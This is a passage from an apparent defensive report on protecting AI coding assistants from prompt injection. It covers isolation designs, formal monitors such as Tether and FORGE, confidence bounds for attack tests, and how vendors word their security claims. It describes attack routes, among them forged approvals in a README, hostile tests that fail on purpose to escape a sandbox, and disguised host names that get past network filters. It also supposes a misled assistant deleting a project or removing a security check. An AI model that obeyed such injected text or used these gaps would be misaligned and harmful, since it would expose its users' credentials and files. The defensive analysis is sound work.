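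Some coding work is just as predictable, since projects in the same language often have the same build steps and common errors. However, Foerster and colleagues acknowledge that such designs have a basic limitation when the untrusted data itself specifies the required steps. A README with build instructions is an example. They also found that an attacker can steer an agent from one planned branch to another by showing it false information, such as a fake cookie notice that leads to a malicious site. A false error message could probably do the same in a coding task.

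Running the tests is a more serious problem because the interpreter treats it as a single planned step. Whatever the tests then do involves no further tool calls, so no policy checks it. A coding assistant built like CaMeL therefore still needs a sandbox around everything it executes.

### Does isolation block too much?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object that cutting every link between outside text and the assistant's actions also blocks legitimate information, such as a genuine approval in their travel refund example. They point out that a new approval or an expired permission should sometimes change what an agent does next.

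The designers had conceded part of this objection before Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian raised it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that agents meant for arbitrary tasks are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. They recommend building agents for particular applications instead, and accept that those agents will refuse some work. Costa and colleagues offer a partial solution in FIDES, which doesn't block all untrusted information. It can accept untrusted text in one argument while requiring a trusted source for another. It can also let through a yes-or-no answer, but somebody has to decide which answers to accept.

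The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that separating data from instructions is justified for simple uses, and they propose that a system outside the model should check claims against reliable records. Such a system would fit into CaMeL or FIDES as another trusted source. The two sides still disagree about how much useful work counts as simple, and for coding assistants the low completion rates in the reruns give the objection some support.

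The objection is much weaker against the five limits on the running example. A sandbox restricts what the assistant can do with the README, but the assistant can still read it and follow its genuine instructions for running the tests. With a CaMeL-style planner, the test command would be an untrusted value, and a strict policy would block it unless the developer had typed it into the request.

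## What formal verification proves and leaves out

A sandbox or a CaMeL-style interpreter protects the credential only if the software that enforces its limits works as intended. Developers mostly check this by testing, which covers only the cases they thought of. A formal proof can cover every possible sequence of actions, of any length. But the proof applies to a mathematical model of the software, and someone still has to show that the model matches the actual software.

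### The parts of a proof claim

A proof claim consists of a model that defines the possible states and actions, a property the model is supposed to have, and assumptions that connect the model to the real system.

Schneider's rule against sending after a read, applied to the credential file, makes a small example. The monitor's two states become a flag that is off at the start and stays on after the first read. The property is that no send ever follows a read of the credential. The proof goes by induction on the number of actions:

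1. Before the first action, nobody has read the file and the flag is off.
2. Suppose that after *n* actions the flag is on if anyone has read the file. If the next action is a read, the flag goes on. If it is a send, the monitor allows it only with the flag off, so nobody has read the file yet. Any other action changes nothing relevant.
3. The statement therefore still holds after *n* + 1 actions, and so after any number.

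The argument does not depend on the README's contents or the language model's behavior, so it holds for every wording of an attack. It assumes that the monitor sees every read and send, that nobody can reset the flag from outside, and that the credential exists in only one file.

Even with this proof, the software might not enforce the policy. The harness could have a bug, or it might not call the monitor when the assistant uses a built-in web tool. The policy might also not match what the developer wants. For example, it might protect one key but leave out a second key in another file that matters just as much.

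Small changes to a policy can introduce errors that are easy to miss. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, describe an agent that may delete object B once and object A once, with the permissions listed in that order. Someone then widens the first permission to cover either object. Deleting A now uses up the first permission, so the agent can then delete A again but not B. Their system checks revisions for lost workflows. Of 51 revisions they wrote, it certified all 21 that kept every permitted workflow and none of the 30 that broke one.

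Raising a limit from one email to two also passes that check, since everything the agent could do before still works. Whether a second email is acceptable depends on what the user wanted. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes the same problem for security software that AI coding agents wrote and proved. It identifies "a correct proof of a wrong specification" as the remaining risk and human review of the specification as the defence.

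### Comparison with an agent that never obeys

For prompt injection, even choosing which property to prove is hard. The strictest candidate is noninterference, which requires that nothing the attacker receives depends on the user's secrets. An assistant that uses the user's calendar to answer meeting requests violates this even when it works as intended. Counting every obeyed injection as a failure would also be wrong, because if an email orders the assistant to send the calendar, the sender learns only what an ordinary meeting request would have revealed.

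In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Brijesh Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent. Both follow the same plan under the same monitor, but the reference agent's model never obeys untrusted content. In simplified notation, let *R*(*s*, *a*) be everything the attacker observes from the real agent when the user's secret is *s* and the attacker supplies content *a*, and let *N*(*s*, *a*) be the same for the reference agent. The real agent leaks the difference between two secrets if, for some *a*,

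*R*(*s*₁, *a*) ≠ *R*(*s*₂, *a*).

It is relatively secure if, for every such pair of secrets, there is also some content *b* with

*N*(*s*₁, *b*) ≠ *N*(*s*₂, *b*).

An injection therefore must not let the attacker distinguish anything that the ordinary task wouldn't have let them distinguish. The calendar passes this test, but a password reset code fails it if the agent holds the code and the reference agent never sends it.

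The definition is sometimes too permissive. Suppose an agent's job is to tell strangers whether they have guessed a secret number. If an injection makes the agent reveal the number, the agent still counts as relatively secure, because for any two possible numbers, some guess would have received a different answer for each. Dongol also defines a stricter version that excludes this case, and the fence theorem below holds for that version too.

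### The fenced summariser

Alice asks an agent to summarise an email. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, a planner sets a fixed sequence of steps to look up her account number, read the email and write the summary. The email contains an instruction to fetch a web address that includes the account number. If the model follows it, whoever runs that website receives the number. The reference agent never fetches anything, so the real agent is not relatively secure.

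Dongol then has the monitor withdraw the fetch tool as soon as the agent reads the email. The model can still attempt the call, but the monitor blocks it, and Alice gets her summary.

The fence theorem extends this to every plan and to every choice of which texts the model obeys. It has several conditions:

- At the first untrusted read, the monitor revokes every tool that an injection can call, and nothing restores those tools later.
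- Each injection causes a single tool call.
- The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, so its timing can't depend on a secret or on an earlier refusal.
- The attacker sees the content and order of the agent's messages, but not their timing or the monitor's refusals.

The proof runs the two agents side by side. When the real agent attempts an injected call, the reference agent waits. The monitor refuses the call without changing its state, so both agents are still where they were. They take all other steps together, and the attacker observes the same messages from both. For runs that may never end, the proof must also assume that the model eventually stops attempting injected calls, because otherwise the reference agent would wait forever.

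If the agent already holds private data when it opens the email, and the fence goes up just afterwards, an injected call can send that data in between. Similarly, if Alice approves "the next email" instead of a particular text, an injected call can use up her approval by sending a different email before the planned reply.

The proofs make up much of about 31,600 lines written for Isabelle, a program that checks proofs. Claude Code helped write them, but Isabelle should reject a faulty proof whoever wrote it. Isabelle can't detect an unsuitable definition, and the list of conditions deserves more attention than the proof.

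Relative security also doesn't measure usefulness, since a monitor that refuses every call satisfies it. If Alice's task had required a reply after reading, a fence on sending would have blocked the reply, but the reference agent would have been blocked too, so the loss wouldn't count against relative security.

Most coding assistants fall outside the theorem. Dongol excludes agents whose model chooses every tool call, because there is no reference agent to compare them with unless a plan is fixed before the first untrusted read. Claude Code and Codex choose each call based on the previous result. The framework also excludes tools whose reply depends on the call. Read literally, this rules out a shell. Nor does the framework cover harmful actions that leak nothing, so a misled assistant could delete the project or remove a security check without violating relative security.

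The idea behind the fence still seems useful. It is sensible to cut off the network before a coding assistant opens a stranger's files and to leave it off for the rest of the session. But the reasons are the ordinary ones for blocking network access, and a vendor couldn't cite the fence theorem as proof that its product is safe.

### Monitors for tool calls and shell commands

Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, address the shell directly. Their system handles each command in four steps:

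1. It runs the command in a temporary layer over the file system, so that changes don't reach the real files, and holds outgoing network requests at a proxy.
2. It records the command's system calls, which are requests to the operating system, and translates them into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as "read", "copy" and "upload".
3. A monitor written in Lean checks these actions against a policy and keeps a sensitivity label for every file.
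4. If the policy permits the actions, Tether commits the changes and forwards the requests. Otherwise it discards them.

In the Tether example, an agent is allowed to upload a status report. It uploads the report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and refuses the second because the report has inherited the inventory's label. A check of the command's text alone would treat both uploads alike. In the running example, Tether would also refuse the connection if a test opened a credential file labeled "secret" and then tried to contact an outside server, whether or not the model had read the README.

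FORGE, which Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) describe in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, intercepts the agent's tool calls. It keeps a graph of which messages and results may have influenced which later actions. The user writes the policy in Datalog, a simple logical language. One rule blocks any action that sends data outside and depends on both untrusted input and a secret. Datalog is restricted enough that the policy check always finishes, which isn't guaranteed for arbitrary programs.

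| | Tether | FORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Proved about the policy | Seven properties of a 24-rule policy, for action sequences of any length; for example, secret data reaches only local hosts | No machine-checked proof of a particular policy |
| Proved about the enforcing code | General properties of the Lean monitor; for example, adding a permissive rule can't override a denial | No machine-checked proof |
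| Only tested | The translation from system calls to abstract actions | The working system, on benchmarks and in case studies |
| Must be trusted | The operating system's kernel, the tracing, the temporary layer, the proxy, the translation, and Lean's checker, compiler and runtime | The code that intercepts actions, the record of dependencies and the monitor |
| Shell use | Foreground commands and the programs they start | The tool call that starts a command, but not raw network connections |

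FORGE guarantees that an action the policy denies never runs, provided that the monitor intercepts every relevant action and receives accurate facts about it. Palumbo and colleagues give a short argument that this holds by construction. The word "formal" in their title mainly describes the policy language, which has an exact meaning. A language model can translate written rules into Datalog, but they warn that the translation carries no guarantee and needs checking.

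In tests on AgentDojo, with a prompt that repeated the user's request, FORGE reduced the attack success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 83.7% to 62.5%. Excluding attacks whose tool calls FORGE had blocked, the attack success rate was 0.2%. The remaining attacks involved the agent's final written answer, which FORGE didn't check in that set-up.

FORGE has also run with the coding assistant in VS Code, where it blocked "git push" until security scanners had checked every recent edit. This ensures that the scans run, but they could still miss a malicious change. If the assistant runs a stranger's test suite, FORGE could check the command that starts the tests, but presumably not a connection that the tests open.

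Tether covers that connection, so its weak point is the translation from system calls. Sistla and colleagues tested it by generating file operations with known correct labels, carrying them out through randomly chosen shell commands and comparing the results. They also had a language model attack the system on ten tasks. The attacks' success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions as they fixed the gaps the model found. An early version missed hard links, which give a file a second name. Proofs about the abstract actions can't reveal this mistake, because they start from actions the translation has already produced.

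On two benchmarks, Tether blocked all 344 attacks in scope and 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs. Claude Code's auto mode blocked 91.6% of the same attacks and 9.7% of the harmless runs. The comparison favours Tether because it includes only runs whose actions Tether can model, and because Sistla and colleagues refined their policy on benchmark runs. They estimate that 28.2% of runs on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other require a judgement about content that no formal monitor can make, such as whether the code in a file the agent is allowed to edit is malicious.

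The prototype also doesn't model what background processes and databases do, although a stricter policy can block them, and it decrypts secure web traffic only for simulated sites. It raised some false alarms when searches opened secret files along with everything else. Still, this is the most relevant of these proofs for protecting a credential from tests written by a stranger, because it concerns what programs do after they start.

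Related projects rely on similar assumptions. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) checks its central theorems in Lean but leaves the deployer to show that the monitor catches every relevant effect. The guarantee in *Containment Verification* (2026) doesn't depend on how the AI model behaves, but it requires the boundary policy and the verification software to be correct and the modelled effects to match the real ones.

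### How seL4 states its limits

The much older seL4 project shows how precise such a list can become. seL4 is a small operating-system kernel with about 10,000 lines of verified code. Its proofs show that the C code behaves as the specification describes and, in some configurations, that the compiled program does too. Other proofs show that one application can't change or learn another's data without authorisation, if the system's builders have set up the access rights correctly.

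The developers publish the remaining assumptions in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. Among them are these:

- About 340 lines of assembly code, in the version for ARM processors, are correct.
- The hardware works as its specification describes, and nobody has tampered with it.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in a correct initial state.
- Devices that can access memory without going through the processor don't overwrite the kernel.
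- For the confidentiality proof, the hardware model contains every channel through which information can leak.

The developers say they know the last assumption is false. The proof covers storage inside the kernel but not timing, so a program might still learn something from how long an operation takes. They also acknowledge that part of their reasoning about virtual memory, which keeps programs out of each other's memory, depends on people having listed all the necessary conditions.

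According to the seL4 project, nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since the developers completed the main proof in 2009. Since then, they have found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including the start-up code. This is the project's own account, but it is good evidence that proofs of this kind work. It also suggests that anyone looking for faults should begin with the proof's assumptions.

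For Tether, the corresponding list includes the host machine's entire kernel. An ordinary Linux kernel has far more code than seL4, and most of it has no such proof. Replacing Linux with seL4 would shrink this part of the trusted computing base, but the tracing, translation and labels would still need their own support.

### Malicious text and compromised machines

The monitors restrict the effects of the model's actions, even when an attacker controls the model. This makes it possible to prove, for a formal model of the system, a property such as "no program in this environment sends data labelled secret to an outside host". None of these systems is meant to provably recognise every malicious input. A proof needs an exact property, and the impossibility results show that the README's text alone isn't enough to determine whether its claim of approval is an attack. "The assistant detects prompt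 injection" could become a theorem only if "prompt injection" were first given a much narrower definition.

Tether's proofs assume that the attacker can't bypass or alter the monitor. Local compromise can break this assumption, because an intruder on the developer's machine may be able to do both. The proofs would still hold for the original system, but the developer would no longer be running that system.

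## Which defence claims can be defended, and how to word them

None of these proofs covers Claude Code, Codex or a similar product as a whole. Vendors of these products can still make accurate claims about protecting the credential, but the evidence required depends on the kind of claim.

| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence it needs | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal prevention | "The assistant prevents prompt injection" | No available evidence would be enough | Any successful attack |
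| Exclusion of one outcome by construction | "Commands in this environment can't read the credential file" | A check of the active settings, a review of the enforcing code, and attempts to read the file | One command that reads it while the stated conditions hold |
| Measured reduction | "The classifier reduced successful attacks in this test from 8% to 1%" | The same test with and without the classifier, with the number and type of attempts | A fair repetition with a clearly worse result |
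| Coverage | "Every command the assistant issues passes this check" | A list of all the ways to issue a command, and a test of each | One command that skips the check |
| Out of scope | "The sandbox doesn't cover helper programs" | A search for other gaps | A gap missing from the list |

A coverage claim, such as "every command is checked", is easy to mistake for a stronger claim. The check might approve every command, so the claim is worth little without evidence about the check itself. Out-of-scope statements make the other claims more accurate if each appears next to the claim it limits.

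### Why nobody can defend "prevents prompt injection"

A vendor defending this claim would have to show that no text in any file can make the assistant act against its user's wishes. Testing cannot show this because there are too many possible texts to try. A proof cannot show it either if a forged approval looks exactly like a genuine one, unless the assistant refuses both.

David C advises readers of the NCSC's blog to be suspicious of products that "claim they can 'stop' prompt injection". He recommends vendors who understand how their product reduces the risk. He also warns security teams that no product can remove the risk completely, and that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

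The word "prevents" is fine in a narrower claim. A developer who keeps the credential out of the container can say that this prevents the tests from reading it there, because someone can check that the container doesn't have it.

### How to support a claim without a proof

Checking a claim such as "commands in this environment can't read the credential file" starts with the configuration settings in force, which can differ from those in the file the developer edited. Claude Code, for example, merges lists of permitted and forbidden paths from several settings files, and its sandbox panel shows the result.

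The next step is to put a fake credential in the same place and try to read it from inside the sandbox. The tester should also read it from outside, to confirm that the test can detect a successful read. Anthropic recommends a similar check and warns that a command the user types at Claude Code's own shell prompt usually runs outside the sandbox, so the user has to ask Claude to run it.

A few such tests give strong evidence about a deterministic control, because rewording the README doesn't change the result. With a model-based control, one refusal is weak evidence that it will refuse the next attempt.

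Code review can find routes that the tester didn't think of, such as a helper program that reads files on a command's behalf. An outside attack exercise is useful because the attackers don't share the developers' assumptions. Its report should state how much time the attackers had, whether they could read the source code and how often they could retry. Two days without a successful attack is much weaker evidence of security if the attackers knew nothing about the product.

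A tester can check a coverage claim by comparing the operating system's log of every program that starts with the harness's log of every check. If a command from the assistant appears in the first log without a matching check in the second, the claim is false. The wording matters because a command such as "npm test" starts further programs that the harness does not check. A harness may therefore check "every command the assistant issues" without checking "every program that runs".

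Coverage claims have failed in practice. Docker describes a flaw in Cursor, CVE-2026-22708, that the security firm Pillar Security disclosed in January 2026. The researchers showed that dangerous actions could go ahead without asking the user for approval, even with a list of permitted commands in place. Many teams had assumed that the list prevented this.

A claim of a measured reduction needs a comparison on the same tasks, including how many the assistant completed. The claim must also name the setting. By VentureBeat's figures, "Opus 4.6 resists this attack" would be true in a restricted coding environment and false in a graphical interface.

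OWASP recommends basing confidence in AI-written code on adversarial testing and independent analysis rather than on all tests passing. The same advice suits the assistant's own protections, since a vendor's tests mostly cover failures the vendor has already thought of.

### What zero successes can show

Suppose that testers make *n* independent attempts, each of which succeeds with probability *p*. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

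(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. With 300 attempts and no success, the bound is about 1%. If the true rate were higher, the chance of all 300 attempts failing would be less than 5%.

Doctors use the same rule to estimate the risk of complications that haven't occurred yet. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, an article for surgeons, credits it to the statistician Hanley, who wrote about it in 1983. The Decoder wrote that Opus 5 "may have solved" prompt injection in the browser after no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. By the same rule, even if the scenarios were independent, that result would be compatible with a success rate of up to 2.3%.

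An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability 1%, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

The two calculations can be combined:

| Attempts in the test, none successful | Upper bound per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
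| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

To claim that an attacker has at most a 1% chance of succeeding in 100 attempts, a vendor would therefore need to test the defence against about 30,000 independent attempts without a failure. Few tests of coding assistants come close to that number.

The true rate could be well below the upper bound, or even zero. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using the bound in later decisions out of caution can backfire. They recommend taking into account whatever else is known. For prompt injection, this includes how badly published defences did against adaptive attackers, which is a good reason to expect a new defence to do worse than its first test suggests.

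### Correlated attempts and adaptive attackers

Both formulas assume that the attempts are independent, which they rarely are. Suppose the 300 attempts are 10 planted lines, each tried 30 times. If a line that fails once nearly always fails again, the test provides little more information than 10 attempts would, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 26%.

Correlation affects repeated attacks differently. Suppose every attempt succeeds in one of 100 projects and fails in the other 99. The average success rate is 1%, and the probability that at least one of 100 attempts on a randomly chosen project succeeds is also 1%, rather than the 63% expected if attempts were independent. The developer with the vulnerable project is still unprotected, because the first attempt there succeeds.

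Real results show some of this pattern. The Decoder reported a 4.7% success rate for one attempt against Claude Opus 4.5. At that rate, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed 38% of the time, and at least one of a hundred 99%. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, so some cases seem to have been much harder than others. For Opus 5, the chart that Schneier on Security reproduces shows 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15, where independent attempts would give about 3%. The 0.2% is rounded, which could explain part of this smaller difference.

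An adaptive attacker is a more serious problem for both calculations. The success rate can rise as the attacker learns from each failure, so the 63% may be too low. The 3/*n* bound covers only attacks like those in the test, so it doesn't apply to this attacker.

David C suggests logging failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably have to refine the attack and the failures could give an early warning. This is sensible for a service that the attacker can reach only through its operator. But an attacker who writes a README can refine the text on another computer, where the victim's log won't record any failures.

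Testing with adaptive attackers produces better evidence, but the results still have to be described accurately. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports a 1% attack success rate for an attacker who adapted and combined several known techniques. It calls this "meaningful risk rather than a solved problem". That description is fair because the figure covers one attacker's methods, and an attacker with other methods may do better.

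### Three claims, rewritten

The claim **"prevents prompt injection"** can be rewritten as a measured reduction. The following statement is about an invented product, with invented figures:

> In October 2026, we tested version 3.1 with model M and default settings on 300 projects by different authors. Each README contained a differently worded request to send out a fake cloud credential. The assistant never sent the credential with the content classifier on, but sent it in 24 projects with the classifier off. For independent attacks like these, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is 1%. The assistant repaired 91% of the projects with the classifier and 93% without it. We did not test attackers who revise an attack after seeing it fail or who put hostile code in a project's tests, and they may succeed.

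This is too long for an advertisement. "Fewer successful injections in our tests", with a link to the full statement, would fit and would still be true.

**"Sandboxed"** can become an exclusion claim only with several conditions. Claude Code's sandbox is a good example because Anthropic documents it in unusual detail. As of October 2026, commands inside the sandbox could read most files on the computer by default, including credential files. If the sandbox couldn't start, Claude Code ran commands without it. If a command failed inside the sandbox, Claude could propose running it again outside, and an allow rule that matched the command also approved the retry.

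In the running example, that last default could undo the protection. A developer who has allowed "npm test" and turned on the sandbox might expect the stranger's tests to stay inside it. But if the tests fail there, Claude may rerun them with the developer's full rights, without a prompt. Hostile tests could presumably fail on purpose. A developer who has changed these defaults and made the checks could write:

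> With Claude Code 2.1.285 on Linux, shell commands that Claude runs can't read the cloud credential file if the sandbox and its file restrictions are on, the file is on the sandbox's deny list, no command is exempt from the sandbox, rerunning commands outside it is disabled, and Claude Code is set not to start without it. On 2 November 2026, a sandboxed command run by Claude failed to read a fake credential in that location, and the same command succeeded outside the sandbox. Claude's file tools, helper programs and hooks run outside the sandbox and need separate limits. This statement doesn't cover other copies of the credential, or flaws in the sandbox or the operating system.

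**"The user approves every action"** is a coverage claim, and in auto mode it is simply false, because a classifier reviews actions in the user's place. It isn't quite true in Manual mode either. According to Anthropic's security page of August 2026, Claude Code asks there before it edits files or runs most commands, but it runs a built-in set of read-only commands such as "cat" without asking. A command that prints the credential file might therefore run without a prompt, although sending the contents to a stranger's server should trigger one. After checking, a vendor could write:

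> Claude Code 2.1.285 shows the user a prompt before Claude edits a file or runs a command outside the built-in read-only set, provided it is in Manual mode with no allow rules, hooks or mods, and automatic approval of sandboxed commands is off. On 2 November 2026, a tester triggered every built-in editing and command tool and saw a prompt each time. The user approves only the text of a command. After the user approves "npm test", the project's tests can do anything the user's account can do, including sending out the credential.

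A developer with a stranger's project most needs the information in the last two sentences. The GhostApproval flaws also showed that a prompt can name the wrong file, so the tester should compare what each prompt displays with what then happens.

### How vendors word their claims

Vendors' pages contain all these kinds of claim, sometimes within one paragraph. Anthropic announced Claude Code's sandbox in a blog post, *Beyond permission prompts* (2025). Most of the other wording compared here comes from undated documentation, including OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Cursor's *Agent Security*, Mistral AI's *Security* and several pages by GitHub about its Copilot cloud agent, which runs on GitHub's servers. For undated pages, the table gives the month the text was online.

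| Product and date | Wording | Kind | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, October 2025 (Anthropic) | "ensures that even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated" | Universal prevention of harm | Too broad |
| Claude Code, October 2025 (Anthropic) | "safely reduces permission prompts by 84%" | Measured reduction | Measures interruptions, not attacks |
| Claude Code, October 2026 (Anthropic) | "not a complete isolation boundary" | Out of scope | Accurate, with a list of gaps |
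| Codex, June 2026 (OpenAI) | "By default, the agent runs with network access turned off" | Exclusion | Easy to test for commands; the web search tool has its own setting |
| Copilot cloud agent, June 2026 (GitHub) | "cannot approve or merge a pull request" | Exclusion | Exact and easy to test |
| Copilot cloud agent, June 2026 (GitHub) | Comments by users without write access "are never presented to the agent" | Coverage | Testable, but limited to comments |
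| Copilot cloud agent, July 2026 (GitHub) | The firewall "prevents outbound connections to unauthorized hosts" | Exclusion | Too broad without its exceptions |
| Copilot cloud agent, August 2026 (GitHub) | "Sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall" | Out of scope | Belongs next to the July wording |
| Cursor, September 2026 (Cursor) | "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary" | Out of scope | Clear about Cursor's settings for running commands without a prompt |
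| Vibe Code Web, May 2026 (Mistral AI) | Outside content is "treated as data for reasoning" | Sounds like an exclusion | Describes an intention, since models don't enforce it |

Anthropic's wording has improved the most. The 2025 post also said that a compromised Claude Code couldn't steal SSH keys or contact an attacker's server. This holds only if the sandbox covers every route to the keys and every permitted host is safe. The current documentation warns that permitting a broad domain such as github.com can let data out. It adds that code in the sandbox may reach other hosts by disguising the address it connects to, because the filter relies on the host name the program supplies. Another Anthropic page, from June 2026, says that isolation "reduces the impact of a breach, but it does not eliminate risk", which is wording that would suit most products.

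GitHub's claim about merging is probably the best in the table. It covers one action, GitHub's servers enforce the restriction, and any customer can test it. GitHub also holds back automated build jobs by default until a person with write access approves them. Readers have to combine two pages to understand the firewall claim. The August page says the firewall applies only to processes the agent starts through its shell tool, not to MCP servers or set-up steps. An accurate short version would be "blocks connections to unlisted hosts from the agent's shell commands, though sophisticated attacks may get around it".

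The claim about comments is narrower than it may sound. A stranger's visible instructions can still reach the model if a maintainer assigns the agent an issue the stranger wrote, or if the agent reads them in the project's files.

OpenAI makes another exclusion claim that closely fits the running example. In the cloud version of Codex, secrets are available only during environment set-up, and OpenAI removes them before the agent starts. If this works as described, neither the README nor the tests can expose the credential while the agent is working. But OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, online in May 2026, states that set-up scripts have full internet access, so a hostile package installed during set-up could read the credential and send it out. The developer should leave the credential out of the set-up unless something there needs it.

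Snowflake wrote in June 2026 that the sandbox for its CoCo assistant is "intentionally scoped to Bash", the shell, while file edits and database commands go through approval prompts. This scope statement is useful because it describes what happens outside the sandbox.

Cursor's pages are inconsistent about whether terminal commands need approval by default. In October 2025, Cursor wrote that any terminal command the agent suggested needed approval by default, and its September 2026 page still has similar wording. An August 2026 page for business customers lists "Auto-review" as the default from version 3.6 onwards. In that mode, permitted commands run without a prompt, others run in a sandbox where possible, and a language model decides on the rest. The default may differ between account types, but neither page explains this. A user who wants to rely on approval should check the setting itself.

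Cursor recommends a basic text editor for projects the user doesn't trust, because its own restricted mode disables the AI features.

### When a claim expires

All of these claims describe a product at a certain time. Five kinds of change should lead to a new test:

| What changes | What to test again | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Every measured reduction, and any check in which a model decides | A vendor replaces the model behind its action reviewer |
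| The tools | Coverage claims, and exclusions that a new tool could get around | A developer adds an MCP server, which Copilot's firewall doesn't cover |
| Default permissions | Claims about approval | Auto mode became the default in Claude Code |
| The sandbox | Exclusions that depend on it | Codex 0.115 changed its Linux sandbox and dropped support for an older Windows set-up |
| Known attacks | Measured reductions, and exclusions whose assumptions the attack breaks | Someone publishes a way out of the sandbox |

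A new model doesn't affect a file permission that the operating system enforces, so the vendor doesn't need to retest the permission for every model. The vendor does need to repeat the attack tests, even if the new model is more capable, because an attack that the old model ignored may work on the new one.

Small changes to a sandbox can make a claim about it true or false. Claude Code users can turn off reruns outside the sandbox in their personal settings, but before version 2.1.285, a project's own settings could turn them back on. The developer in the example could have turned reruns off and checked the setting in another project, and the stranger's repository could still have turned them back on. A claim tested on 2.1.285 therefore doesn't apply to a colleague who hasn't updated.

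A claim should also name the model and the date of the test, because the vendor can change a model or classifier on its own servers without changing the version number on the developer's machine. Testers can automate the attempt to read a fake credential and repeat it after every update, since it takes only seconds. Attack tests take much longer, so a vendor could rerun a small set for each release and the full set, with people trying new attacks, whenever the model changes. The vendor should also set a date for the next full test even if the product doesn't change, because attackers will keep finding new methods.
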